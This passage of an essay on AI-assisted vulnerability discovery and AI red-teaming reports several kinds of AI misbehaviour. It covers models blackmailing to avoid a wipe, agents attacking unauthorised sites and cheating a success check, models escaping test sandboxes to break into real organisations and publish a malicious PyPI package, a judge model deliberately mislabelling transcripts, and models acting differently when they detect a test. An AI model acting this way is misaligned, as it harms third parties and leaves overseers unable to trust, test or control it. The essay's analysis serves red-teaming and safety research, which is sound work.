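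| Success of automation | 69% of scenarios | 69.5% of cases in which a user tried a challenge with a script |

The two figures of about 69% are close by coincidence, because they measure different things.

The two studies disagree partly because their targets differed. A set challenge has a weakness that its designer expects users to find, and the site confirms success at once, which suits a script that tries hundreds of variations. In one session, a script got hidden data out of a database assistant on its 614th try. The defences in the other study had been built to stop known attacks, and the benchmark's stock attack failed in every scenario. Attackers had to adapt, and people did that better than the automated search.

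"Automation" also means something different in each study. On Crucible, a person chose the idea and wrote the script. Of the 347 cases that Mulla and colleagues counted as automated, 187 also included attempts by hand. Their result therefore compares people with tools to people without them. The purely automated cases succeeded more often than the mixed ones (77% against 63%), but people wrote those scripts too.

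The comparison also depends on how successes are counted. Nasr and colleagues credited people with a scenario if anyone in the competition solved it. Up to several hundred people tried each one, while the search had a single run and might have done much better with repeated attempts. Only three people tried all 29 scenarios, and the search beat two of them. Under the same collective rule, the difference between manual and automated attacks in Crucible almost disappears, because users solved at least 28 of the 30 challenges by hand and 29 with automation.

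Crucible's users also chose whether to automate. Mulla and colleagues point out that people rarely write a script for a challenge they can solve in minutes, which helps explain why successful manual attempts were usually faster. Users who can write such scripts may be better attackers, so their skill may explain part of the higher success rate of automated attempts.

Both studies counted successes, whether the method was old or new, so neither measured who finds new kinds of attack. Both also used models from 2025 or earlier. Attackers and targets have improved since, so the gap could now be wider, narrower or reversed. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) still describes automation as an addition to human expertise, but that is a view about how to organise the work and doesn't update the figures.

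### Multiplying attacks to train a filter

Defenders can also use automated tools to generate variants. Peng and colleagues assume that some jailbreaks will always get through, and try to block the rest of a class soon after seeing one example. They gave their system one successful prompt from each of six known strategies. A language model summarised how each prompt worked and wrote 1,000 similar ones aimed at other harmful requests. The researchers then used these, along with harmless prompts, to train a filter that checks each input before it reaches the chatbot.

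They tested the filter on three chatbots from 2023 and 2024. It cut the success rate of further attacks using the same strategies by a factor of more than 240. They also tested it on variants of each strategy, for example replacing one cipher with Morse code, and the success rate still fell by a factor of more than 15. The filter refused only slightly more harmless requests than before.

Training the filter on the full set of generated variants, rather than only the original examples, cut the share of attacks that got past it from about 12% to 1.3% across the two sets of attacks combined. Another defence, which used a language model to write text patterns for blocking the attacks, also did well on the original strategies but lost much more of its effectiveness on the altered ones.

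The altered attacks were variants of strategies already shown to the filter, so the test doesn't show that the filter would stop a new class of attack. Peng and colleagues make the same distinction, describing automated red-teaming as a search for novel attacks and their own method as a way to generate more attacks like those already observed.

The results of Nasr and colleagues also suggest caution about attackers who adapt. They tested four similar filters, at least three of which had been trained on known attacks. Their search got past three of the four more than 90% of the time and past the other 71% of the time. Peng and colleagues would respond to a successful attack by retraining the filter.

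That requires someone to notice the attack. In their experiment, they assume that the developer can tell afterwards that an answer was harmful, even if too late to stop it. They warn that the approach is a poor fit where a single harmful answer could do serious damage, because the filter can adapt to a new kind of jailbreak only after one has worked.

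## Can AI agents recognise new classes as well as find variants?

Some AI agents now do much of a security researcher's work, reading source code, guessing where it could fail, testing the guess and explaining the result. By contrast, a language model attached to syzkaller or a jailbreak generator mostly supplies inputs. Most of the agents' documented discoveries still belong to classes that people had already described. The clearest exception is from August 2026, when a researcher reported that an AI system had proposed the idea behind a new class of web attack.

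### Starting from a known flaw

One of the first widely reported finds by an AI agent came from a project that set out to look for variants. In 2024 Project Zero's Big Sleep, a system based on Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Pro, found a memory error in the database SQLite in time for the developers to fix it before release. The team said it looked for variants because attackers kept exploiting variants of patched flaws and fuzzing wasn't catching them (quoted in Willison, 2024, *From Naptime to Big Sleep*).

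Google believed this was the first public example of an AI agent finding an unknown, exploitable memory-safety flaw in widely used software, according to ITPro's *Google's Big Sleep AI model just found a zero-day vulnerability*. But in *From Naptime to Big Sleep*, Hasnain quotes the team's view that a fuzzer built for the target would probably have been at least as effective.

Sean Heelan's find the next year is harder to credit to a fuzzer. Heelan was auditing ksmbd, the part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network, and was testing OpenAI's o3 on a known flaw there when the model reported a different one. He used the model without tools or agent software (Heelan, 2025, *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899, a remote zeroday vulnerability*).

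The new flaw was a use of freed memory, a class of bug that was already decades old. When a user logs off, the kernel frees an object that another thread, serving a second connection, may still be using. A sanitizer can report this only if a test triggers that timing, but o3 found the flaw by reading the code. Willison (2025) quotes Heelan as believing that this was the first public discussion of a language model finding a flaw of that nature.

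### One paragraph of instructions

By 2026 people had to specify much less. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) put a program and its source code in an isolated container and gave Anthropic's model Mythos a paragraph that essentially asked it to find a vulnerability. The agent read the code, identified a possible vulnerability, ran the program to test it, added debugging code where that helped, and wrote a report with a working demonstration.

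The researchers gave each agent a different file to keep them all from finding the same bug. A model had rated the files from 1 to 5 by how likely they were to contain something interesting. Another agent then judged whether each report was real and important. People chose the program and wrote the short prompt, but they didn't have to write a harness or a seed.

One find was in FFmpeg, a heavily fuzzed video library. The H.264 video format divides each frame into slices, and FFmpeg keeps a table of which slice each small block of the picture belongs to. The table's entries are 16-bit numbers, and the highest, 65,535, means "no slice yet". The counter that numbers the slices can go higher, so if a frame has 65,536 slices, the last one gets the number 65,535 and the entries for its blocks are identical to empty ones. FFmpeg then treats a block that doesn't exist as a neighbour and writes outside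 its memory.

Ordinary video has only a handful of slices per frame, so a fuzzer that mutates ordinary files is unlikely to produce such a frame. The mistake dates from 2003 and became a vulnerability in 2010, when someone reorganised the code. Carlini and colleagues doubt that an attacker could do much with it. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg cost about $10,000 and also found more important flaws. The mistake is subtle, but reserving a value that real data can also take is a familiar programming error.

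Memory errors suit this method because a sanitizer can confirm them. All 112 Firefox bugs that the researchers found with an earlier model and sent to Mozilla were real. Mythos also found *logic bugs*, in which the program doesn't crash but does something its designers didn't intend. Some of these let a stranger become an administrator of a web application. To find them, the model has to infer what the code is meant to do, for example that a login function should admit only authorised users.

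In those cases the model supplies its own oracle, which is a bigger change than writing seeds or harnesses. If the model can infer what a program ought to do, nobody has to think of each kind of failure beforehand. But the researchers lose their near-perfect check on false reports, and a login bypass is, again, a well-known kind of flaw.

Carlini and colleagues don't claim that the model invents new classes. They write that there are "only so many classes of vulnerabilities", and that most people who find and exploit flaws reuse known classes too. Mozilla reached a similar view from the flaws that Mythos found in Firefox. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports no bug that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. It also rejects the prediction that AI will find kinds of vulnerability that people can't understand, because developers build Firefox in modules that people can reason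 about.

Mozilla may well be right about that, but a new class doesn't have to be hard to understand. The `printf` flaw that crashed the C shell in 1989 was simple once someone had explained it. An AI system could find a class that people had overlooked but would understand at once.

### Two thousand kernel flaws per release

The number of CVE entries per Linux kernel release at least tripled between versions 6.19 and 7.2. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a kernel maintainer, published a graph of the counts. TechSpot (2026) puts them at about 500 per release from version 6.9 to 6.19, about 1,000 from 7.0 and more than 1,500 for 7.2. Linux Magazine's *2,000 Vulnerabilities per Linux Release* gives higher estimates from the same graph, with roughly 1,200 for 7.0 and nearly 2,000 for 7.2.

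TechSpot attributes most of the recent finds to language models and AI code review. It also says that the vast majority are minor or affect obsolete code, and that maintainers have deleted some old drivers instead of repairing them. Linux Magazine points out that the graph counts flaws found rather than flaws present, and that some had probably been in the kernel for years.

A sample from July 2026 illustrates these kinds of flaw. Alsawaf (2026), in *Re: 432 Linux kernel CVEs*, used several of Anthropic's Claude models to sort 481 kernel entries by importance. Cheaper models dismissed the obvious cases, and stronger ones then tried to refute the rest. Nine flaws were serious enough to describe in detail. Five involve the use of freed memory, and the other four let an attacker write outside the allocated memory. In one of the four, the kernel checked a virtual machine's request against a maximum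 number of entries but not against the buffer's real size, much like the missing comparison in the chat server.

Alsawaf doesn't say which of the 481 an AI system found. The security company Securin looks separately at flaws credited to AI in *Don't Judge an AI-Discovered CVE by Its Category*. Memory corruption accounts for 50.1% of the weaknesses in those flaws, compared with 18.4% for all CVE entries in 2026. Injection, the broad category for input that a program runs as code, accounts for 4.2%, compared with 23.0%.

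Securin concludes that AI isn't simply doing what people do, only faster. That may be true, but the difference could also come from what people tell the models to look for. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on memory errors partly because a sanitizer can confirm them and partly because the team knew them best.

We can't tell from these figures whether any of the flaws belongs to a new class. Whoever files an entry must pick a category from the existing catalogue, so the first member of a new class would go under the nearest old heading, as happened with double fetches. To find such a case, someone would have to read the entries one by one for their causes, and few people have time to do that when thousands arrive each year.

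### Copy Fail and the flaws that followed it

The people involved with one group of Linux kernel flaws in 2026 have published enough to establish the order of events. Linux keeps copies of recently used files in memory, in the *page cache*, and runs programs from those copies. A user who may read a file but not change it shouldn't be able to change the copy either. Copy Fail, one of these flaws, let an ordinary user overwrite four bytes of the copy at a time. The user could take over the machine by altering the cached copy of a program that runs with administrator rights, while the file on disk stayed the same.

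*Copy Fail* (Im, 2026) describes how the security company Theori found the kernel vulnerability of that name. Theori researcher Taeyang Lee had studied how programs reach the kernel's encryption code. He noticed that the system call `splice` could pass that code direct references to the page cache, and he suspected that people had paid too little attention to where such memory came from. Theori then ran its AI tool, Xint Code, on the encryption code with a short prompt, which included Lee's observation about `splice` and an instruction to examine everything a user's program could reach. The scan took about an hour, and Copy Fail was its most severe finding.

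This is close to how Stéphane Chazelas found Shellshock, except that a machine did the checking. Lee had a kind of flaw in mind, and the tool found an instance. The company likewise describes the product as analysing an attack surface that a researcher has identified.

Others followed quickly. Kim, in *Dirty Frag*, writes that Copy Fail was the motivation for looking in the kernel's networking code, where two more flaws allowed similar overwriting. The timeline in *Copy Fail and Its Descendants*, by Rice (2026), has Kim reporting both to the kernel's maintainers on 29 or 30 April, within about a day of Copy Fail's publication. (The repair for Copy Fail had been in the public kernel code since 1 April.)

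| Flaw | Made public in 2026 | Found by | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy Fail | 29 April | Taeyang Lee and Xint Code | an AI scan built on Lee's observation |
| Dirty Frag | 7 May | Hyunwoo Kim; Kuan-Ting Chen also reported it | AI-assisted according to Rice; Kim names no tools |
| Fragnesia | 13 May | William Bowling with the V12 team | V12 works with AI agents; their part in this find is unclear |
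| PinTheft | shortly after Fragnesia | Aaron Easu of V12 | as for Fragnesia |

V12 calls Fragnesia a member of the Dirty Frag class in its announcement, quoted by James (2026) in *Linux kernel LPE ("fragnesia", copyfail 3.0)*. According to Rice, the fix for Dirty Frag made the older mistake behind Fragnesia exploitable.

A very short description was enough to produce an attack. Kim had agreed to keep Dirty Frag secret until 12 May, but a fix for one of its two flaws appeared in the public code on 7 May. Brad Spengler, a security researcher, publicly called that fix "copyfail-class". Another researcher, posting as _SiCk, read the code change, recognised the flaw behind it and published a working attack. Rice's timeline lists this as a breach of the agreed secrecy, but _SiCk wrote on Openwall that the attack came entirely from public information.

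Rice sees a pattern in which one AI-assisted find attracts attention and other researchers then use AI to look for similar flaws. Much of the output was worthless. More than 300 public repositories offered versions of the Copy Fail attack, and over 85% of those Rice's company reviewed were copies or had only cosmetic changes. In at least one case, however, a program advertised as an attack on Fragnesia exploited a new flaw, which its author had mistaken for the known one.

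Copy Fail probably did not start a new class. Kim puts it in the same class as Dirty Pipe, a kernel flaw with a 2022 CVE number that also let users overwrite the page cache. Rice defines the class more narrowly, as code that changes data in place without checking whether the memory is shared. But by Rice's account, PinTheft happens because the kernel loses track of who owns a piece of memory and keeps using it after freeing it, so PinTheft shares an effect with the others but has a somewhat different cause.

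### Two old techniques in one attack

The discovery of HTTP/2 Bomb, a web attack published in June 2026, falls between finding a variant and recognising a class. The attack can make most major web servers stop responding. Luong, Phan and Lam (2026) say in *Codex Discovered a Hidden HTTP/2 Bomb* that OpenAI's coding agent Codex found it by combining two techniques known for a decade. One is a compression bomb, a small message that expands to fill a lot of memory. The other keeps a connection open so that the server can't free that memory, a technique known from a tool called Slowloris.

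HTTP/2 Bomb doesn't count as a new class, because a tester who knew the descriptions of both techniques could have thought of combining them. But the agent did make a connection that an expert had overlooked. Although the two techniques seem obvious together, one of the people behind the disclosure had been asked years earlier to review the design of HTTP/2's compression and had missed the attack.

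As with Zenbleed, the credit is confusing. The title names Codex as the discoverer, but the credits quoted in *HTTP/2 Bomb affects Apache httpd, nginx, envoy, & pingora* (Coopersmith, 2026) thank Quang Luong "for discovering the exploit".

### An AI system proposes a class

James Kettle, director of research at the web-security company PortSwigger, tested whether AI could do original security research. Kettle had studied the subject, *HTTP desync*, for four years and could therefore judge the results. Many websites have a front-end server that passes visitors' requests to a back-end server over a shared connection. If the two servers disagree about where one request ends, the leftover text becomes the start of the next visitor's request. An attacker can use this to tamper with other people's requests or receive replies meant for them.

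Kettle's system, the HTTP Terminator, split 138 technical specifications into 15,000 fragments and had a language model invent attacks inspired by each. PortSwigger's *Can AI Do Novel Research?* (2026) reports that the system tried 30,000 candidates on live websites whose owners allow testing, and confirmed about 700 vulnerable systems. To test a candidate, the system sent the attack over one connection, then sent an ordinary request with a known reply over another and checked whether the reply had changed. This oracle didn't specify what the changed reply should look like, so it could flag kinds of desync that nobody knew about.

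The project produced two candidates for a new class. In *Can AI do novel security research?*, Kettle (2026) describes how the first began with a bug in the testing code, which garbled one of the attacks. The garbled version made a website leak memory. Kettle realised that the system had been ignoring dangerous behaviour that wasn't a desync, and added a check for replies that mixed text with binary data. The check flagged a site with a strange block of data at the end of a reply.

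Kettle investigated by hand and found that the server was sending two replies to one request. Unlike known desyncs, this one didn't depend on a disagreement about length. Kettle calls it *response forking* and considers it effectively a new class, but has not found a site where an attacker could exploit it. As with the first fuzzers, the machine triggered the failure and a person worked out what kind it was.

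The second candidate is the important one. The system had found that many servers mishandled requests labelled `multipart/byteranges`, a label meant for replies that contain several parts of a file. Kettle had a model examine the evidence for each finding, suggest one to three explanations, and ask whether any of them had consequences beyond the current attack. He prompted it to extrapolate to the logical extreme, then told it in a follow-up that it wasn't thinking big enough.

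The model observed that the rule for this label was written for replies, and that a server using the same code to read requests and replies would wrongly apply it to requests. From this it sometimes drew the much wider conclusion that "any response-processing feature could be exploited by a request". Kettle named this *Shared-Parser Confusion*.

In the chat server, the equivalent step would be going from "the receipt code lacks a comparison" to "every part of the server that reads a length may lack one". The wider statement about web servers gives a tester a next step, which is to put each feature meant for replies into a request. It also explained why Kettle had previously seen servers act on a `Set-Cookie` line in a request, although normally only a server sends that line.

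The closest earlier description Kettle found was of an attack on the Apache web server by another researcher, Orange Tsai. It overlapped in part, but Tsai hadn't generalised it to other servers. Someone who knew that work could perhaps have made the connection, so the novelty is debatable. Kettle predicts that the class will yield many attacks over the coming years, but there is little evidence so far that it is large.

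Kettle shares the credit for the idea, writing that the system proposed it, a person validated it and "neither of us would have discovered it alone". The model reached the wider conclusion only some of the time, and the same step also produced two lesser ideas that Kettle rates as leads for further research. A person had to see which idea mattered, check it and search for earlier work. Kettle had also written the prompt that asked for a generalisation, but that didn't supply one, just as choosing a fuzzer's target doesn't identify the bug. The model stated the shared cause, which is the part of recognition that machines had not supplied in the earlier cases.

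| Find | Kind of flaw | Had people already described it? |
|---|---|---|
| SQLite, by Big Sleep | memory access outside a buffer | yes |
| ksmbd, by o3 | use of freed memory | yes |
| FFmpeg, by Mythos | a reserved value that real data can reach | yes |
| Copy Fail, by Lee and Xint Code | overwriting the page cache | yes, if Dirty Pipe counts as the same class |
| HTTP/2 Bomb, by Codex | two techniques combined | each technique, but not the combination |
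| Response forking, by the HTTP Terminator | one request, two replies | apparently not; Kettle described it |
| Shared-Parser Confusion, by the HTTP Terminator and Kettle | reply features misused in requests | only in part; a model described it |

One case is limited evidence for a general claim, especially since Kettle built the system, judged the result and chose the field. But the account is unusually detailed and includes the ideas that failed.

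### Failures that turned up in use

Kettle's agents also failed in ways that nobody had set out to test. To make them less cautious, Kettle had led them to believe that they were working in a simulation. Some then tried to attack websites they had no permission to test. Others cheated on the check for a successful attack, which required them to show that they had captured a victim's reply. They described that reply in a way that also matched the attacker's own. One agent accidentally took a working access key from a bank.

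Kettle noticed these failures while running the agents on a real task, not through an audit by another agent. Cheating on the check is reward hacking, which people had described long before. Kettle then added code that blocked each trick, so here too a person noticed a failure and turned it into a rule.

Misbehaviour of this kind is harder for a machine to recognise than a software flaw. A demonstration of Copy Fail either gives the user control of the computer or doesn't. Attacking a website looks the same whether or not its owner has agreed, so an automated auditor would need a list of the allowed sites and would have to think to check it. The discoveries in browsers, kernels and web servers are therefore weak evidence about whether an AI agent could recognise a new kind of failure in another AI model.

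### How much of the work has moved?

Those who think recognition will stay with people can point to Lee's hunch about the page cache and to Kettle's experience. Kettle found that the model made small, useful connections but, even after heavy prompting, struggled with broader ones that Kettle could see. Kettle advises letting the system run by itself and involving a researcher only at the step where each discovery suggests the next.

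The opposing view is that the human share keeps shrinking. Wilson (2026), in *James Kettle on inventing new attack techniques with LLMs*, notes that the system had already devised desync methods that Kettle hadn't thought of. Models can also judge to some extent whether a finding matters. People took about ten years to do this for the `printf` flaw. When professional testers reviewed 198 of Mythos's reports, their severity ratings exactly matched the model's in 89% of cases. However, these flaws were of known kinds, and a new class has no earlier examples to compare with.

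Kettle also ran a small experiment that measures invention more directly, using a technique he had devised but never published, so no model could have learned it from his writing. The technique detects whether a front-end server is rewriting what visitors send. Most servers reject a line above a certain length. If the front-end server makes the text longer, the sender reaches the limit sooner than expected and can work out how much was added.

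Kettle first asked the best models available at the time, in general terms, how to detect such rewriting, and they never came up with the ruler. When he narrowed the question and ruled out an easy answer, they succeeded 5% of the time. He then added a hint, an older trick that also relied on a length limit. The success rate fell back to zero because the models focused on the trick's use of timing and missed the more general idea. Just before publication, Kettle repeated the test with newer models, and GPT 5.6-sol, given the same kind of hint, succeeded 30% of the time.

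This is a single technique, and Kettle adjusted the question until the models could sometimes answer it. Kettle also knew the answer, so he could mark the attempts. In a search for a class that nobody has described, someone or something has to pick out the good idea without knowing the answer.

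## What does the pattern predict for AI red-teaming, and how could the predictions fail?

If tools mostly find variants of failures that someone has already described, four things should happen when red teams test AI models. The table lists these predictions, each with a result that would count against it.

| Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| A burst of variants follows the description of a new class | a serious search finds few variants, or finds them no faster than before |
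| A fix aimed at the reported examples leaves close relatives working | the fix also stops relatives that were not in the training data |
| A clean automated report covers only the classes that the search can produce and detect | failures outside the search keep turning out to be just as rare as those inside it |
| A new oracle or attack surface finds more than further runs of the old search | with the same extra budget, the old search finds as much |

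### A search prompted by a disclosure

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a sealed test environment through an unknown software flaw and then got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic started searching its own records two days later. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes its review of 141,006 test runs, which within a day turned up three incidents in which a Claude model had broken into a real organisation's systems.

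The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, which involve breaking into a practice system to retrieve hidden data. They had been told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave it to them. In one run, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. The earliest incidents dated from April. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything.

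The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported a related case on 4 August. In nine of AISI's 43 test runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

The timing fits the prediction, but the burst was small. Anthropic's first search had missed a set of runs, and a fourth incident turned up among them in August. In September Anthropic reported that it had since scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. By comparison, the search for double fetches in Windows found about 50.

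These incidents also may not have been variants of what OpenAI had described. OpenAI's models exploited a flaw to get out, whereas Claude used a connection that someone had left open, so the incidents are more alike in their result than in their cause. The number of failures found after a disclosure also depends partly on how hard people looked. A better test would date each failure and record how much people searched before and after the disclosure.

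### Training on cases like the test

The best evidence on narrow fixes comes from Anthropic's efforts to stop its models from blackmailing people. In one fictional scenario, a model that handles a company's email learns that an employee is about to wipe the model and is having an affair. Some models threatened to reveal the affair unless he called off the wipe.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, retrained Claude Sonnet 4 in several ways and measured how often it misbehaved in scenarios involving blackmail, sabotage of research, and framing someone for a crime. They also ran a separate automated audit for a wider range of misbehaviour.

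For the narrow fix, Claude wrote tens of thousands of scenarios much like those in the test, and the researchers trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which it had behaved well. In an improved version, the model answered under extra instructions that encouraged it to reason about its values. The researchers then trained it on these better answers with the instructions removed.

The broader fix used "difficult advice", in which a user faces the ethical dilemma and asks the model what to do, so the model itself has no chance to blackmail or sabotage anyone.

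| Training data | Amount of text (tokens, or pieces of words) | Misbehaviour in the test |
|---|---|---|
| None added | none | 22% |
| Test-like cases with good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like cases with reasoning about values | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Difficult advice | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on test-like cases brought no improvement on the separate audit, even when it almost eliminated misbehaviour in the test. The difficult-advice model, trained on about a twenty-eighth as much text, did best on the audit's overall measure of misbehaviour. A developer who looked only at the test would have rated the two models about equal. Kutasov and colleagues call training on test-like cases risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without reducing it much in general.

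Anthropic's released models show a similar difference. Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on test-like cases, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5, which had not trained on test-like cases.

Breadth is only part of the explanation, however. As the last step in making the advice data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without that step, misbehaviour in the test was 19%, so advice data with ordinary answers did little good. In another experiment, documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although they weren't about the test's scenarios. Explanations of why an action is right seem to carry over more than variety for its own sake.

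These results support the prediction, though the audit covers many kinds of misbehaviour, some closely related to the training and others only distantly. A more precise experiment would train a model only on blackmail, then measure sabotage and framing separately. Kutasov and colleagues also think direct training is sensible for narrow problems, such as a single jailbreak.

Broader training didn't close off the whole class either, whereas Weimer's patch did, by keeping web requests away from Bash's parser. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in the original test, while Opus 4 did so up to 96% of the time. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) then looked for other failures in models from several developers. They wrote fictional scenarios, had an auditing model act them out with the model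 under test, and read the transcripts.

They found four more kinds of failure: secret sabotage, help with fraud, deliberately wrong labels, and coaching a person to leak confidential information. In the coaching case, Opus 4.5, one of the models with a perfect blackmail score, tried to email outside auditors about a misleading safety claim. When the system blocked the email, the model gave a hesitant employee the evidence and helped her word a question for a chat channel shared with researchers at other labs. Lynch and colleagues tuned their scenarios to bring out failures, so the results don't show how common such behaviour is in normal use.

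A fix can also leave the same behaviour in place but harder to trigger. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that common remedies can hide misbehaviour until some cue in the prompt brings it back. In some of the paper's experiments, though, training GPT-4.1 on its own answers removed the hidden behaviour.

### Ten thousand tests without a failure

Suppose a company tests a customer-service assistant built on a language model. A program tries to extract other customers' details by generating 10,000 messages that use role-play, false claims of authority and ciphers. The assistant never reveals any details.

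The true failure rate could still be above zero. If it is *p*, and the tests are independent, the chance that all 10,000 pass is (1 − *p*)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05

10,000 × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/10,000. The company can be 95% confident that the assistant fails on fewer than about 3 in 10,000 messages from this generator. The general bound, 3/*n* after *n* tests without a failure, is called the *rule of three*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. The rule is more cautious than the Good–Turing estimate, which would be zero here.

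Now suppose that customers can attach documents, and that the assistant obeys half of the instructions hidden in them. The generator never attaches documents, so the number of tests and the number of failures stay the same. The bound depends only on those two numbers, so it is still 3 in 10,000, as it would be if the assistant obeyed every hidden instruction or none of them.

If one real message in 100 carried such a document, the assistant would fail on at least 0.5% of all messages (0.01 × 0.5), or 50 in 10,000, which is about 17 times the bound. An attacker doesn't have to follow the usual mix of messages, and one who sent only documents with hidden instructions would succeed half the time.

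With 990,000 more messages from the old generator, the company could lower its bound to 3 in a million, but it would still learn nothing about documents. Ten test documents would have a 99.9% chance (1 − 0.5¹⁰) of exposing the problem. Testing the new surface looks effective in this example because the flaw there is so common. If the assistant obeyed only one hidden instruction in 100,000, ten documents would almost certainly not reveal the flaw.

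### What new test scenarios found

Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents are a real example of a gap in test coverage. Anthropic wrote in September that its pre-release tests "did not anticipate them". It had never tried an exercise that gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real and that had no solution within the permitted scope.

It then built one. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, such as planting a malicious package or breaking into another organisation's simulated system. The newer Opus 5 did so in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. A second set of scenarios placed the temptation in ordinary programming work, where the model could finish a task only by probing or breaking out of its test environment. Mythos 5 tried to get out in 59% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in none.

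A third scenario copied parts of the OpenAI incident, but none of the eight production models tested attacked the simulated Hugging Face. So a new scenario doesn't always reveal a failure, even when it is based on a real one.

The high rates call for some caution because the auditing model was trying to provoke bad behaviour. Anthropic also designed these scenarios after it knew what had gone wrong, which should make failures easier to find. Nor are the rates a direct comparison between a new search and more of the old one. For a fair comparison, a red team would have to give its old tests the same extra budget as the new search and count the new kinds of failure each found.

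### Do a model's failures come in classes?

The predictions assume that failures fall into classes with shared causes. In the chat server, an engineer can point to the cause, a missing comparison in the code. Anthropic attributes its incidents to two tendencies: biased reasoning, in which the model interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and recklessness in pursuit of a task. It searched its training data for the origin of the biased reasoning and didn't find a single root cause.

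Anthropic also concluded that the incidents were not a new kind of misalignment, because it had already described milder forms of both tendencies. That is reasonable if the class is "recklessness". But Anthropic's testers knew those descriptions and still hadn't built an exercise that would expose the problem. By the standard used for software, "recklessness" is more like "memory error", too vague to guide a competent person to the next instance. A narrower description, such as "attacks real systems when an exercise has no permitted solution", would have led someone to the right test, and the incidents may well have been new by that description.

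If a model's failures have no clear boundaries between them, two red teams could sort the same transcripts into quite different classes, and counting variants would mean little. A class can still be useful when its cause is unknown. Researchers haven't settled why KataGo misjudges rings of stones, but a person who learned the trick could beat it repeatedly. Red teams could test a class the same way, by giving its description to someone who hasn't seen the original failure and checking whether that person can produce another.

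### Retraining changes everything at once

A software patch usually changes only a few lines of a program, but retraining can alter a model's behaviour anywhere. This is how training on advice about other people's dilemmas could reduce blackmail. Retraining can also cause harmful behaviour unrelated to its target. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a model the company deliberately trained on 80 environments that allowed reward hacking. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked other organisations' systems and gave advice on building bioweapons to satisfy a grader.

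Training meant to improve a model can have side effects too. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) examined models trained to follow written rules of character. None became severely misaligned, but 15% to 40.5% of their answers showed milder misalignment, depending on the type of rules. The rate for gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, was 1%. Some of the answers counted as misaligned only because the judge tagged them as politically sensitive, so these figures may overstate the increase.

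The same fix may work differently on two models. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that two models with identical later training could end up with different values if they had first been trained on different documents about how they should behave.

A software repair can also make an existing mistake exploitable, as the repair for Dirty Frag did with the mistake behind Fragnesia. Software developers rerun old tests after every change to deal with such problems, and AI developers can do the same. Rerunning tests matters more for a model, because finding no failures in one version is weak evidence that the next has none, and a known failure can disappear without anyone having understood it.

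### When the oracle is another model

A sanitizer applies the same rule whatever the program is doing, but red teams often use a language model as the judge, and its verdict can depend on things that should be irrelevant. Lynch and colleagues first noticed this while reading transcripts, then tested it. They gave judges 18 transcripts in which a Claude model had refused its operator's instructions, such as instructions to help with mass surveillance, and asked them only to label whether the model had complied.

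Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of cases when the prompt said that "non-compliant" transcripts would help train future models not to refuse. In its reasoning, it sometimes acknowledged the refusal and then chose the false label to protect refusing. When the prompt reversed the consequence, so that "compliant" labels would count against refusing, the error rate fell to 16.7%.

The rule of three holds only if the judge detects every failure. A judge that missed 85.6% of failures at random would raise the bound in the customer-service example from 3 to about 21 in 10,000. If it missed every failure of one class, the tests would give no bound for that class.

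Judges from other developers made far fewer errors on these transcripts. Gemini 3.1 Pro mislabelled 1.1% and GPT-5.5 mislabelled 11.1%. But Lynch and colleagues had chosen refusals that Claude models tend to care about, so other judges might do worse on other subjects. A stricter definition of compliance also reduced Mythos Preview's error rate to 6.7%, but the model then failed to give a usable label in 75.6% of cases, mostly because it refused.

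Where possible, a red team can check facts, such as whether a file changed or whether the model reached an outside address, instead of asking for an opinion. Anthropic found that one of its monitors would have missed the PyPI incident because the monitor read the model's reasoning, which led it to treat the environment as simulated. Having people check the results helps, but Anthropic's reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms.

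### Models that notice the test

Unlike Bash, which behaves the same whether an attacker or a fuzzer sends the input, a language model may recognise a test and behave differently. Lynch and colleagues cite an experiment in which Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7% when researchers suppressed the model's internal signs that it was being tested.

The rates measured in Anthropic's simulated capture-the-flag exercise may instead overstate how often the models would take severely harmful actions if they believed the people and systems were real. The models took such actions only in runs where they correctly treated the situation as fake in some way. In the original incidents, however, Mythos 5 called the internet a simulation despite plenty of evidence against it.

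This problem undermines the rule of three more directly than a weak judge does. The bound applies only to situations like those in the test, and the model may be responding to a difference between the test and real use that the testers can't see. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

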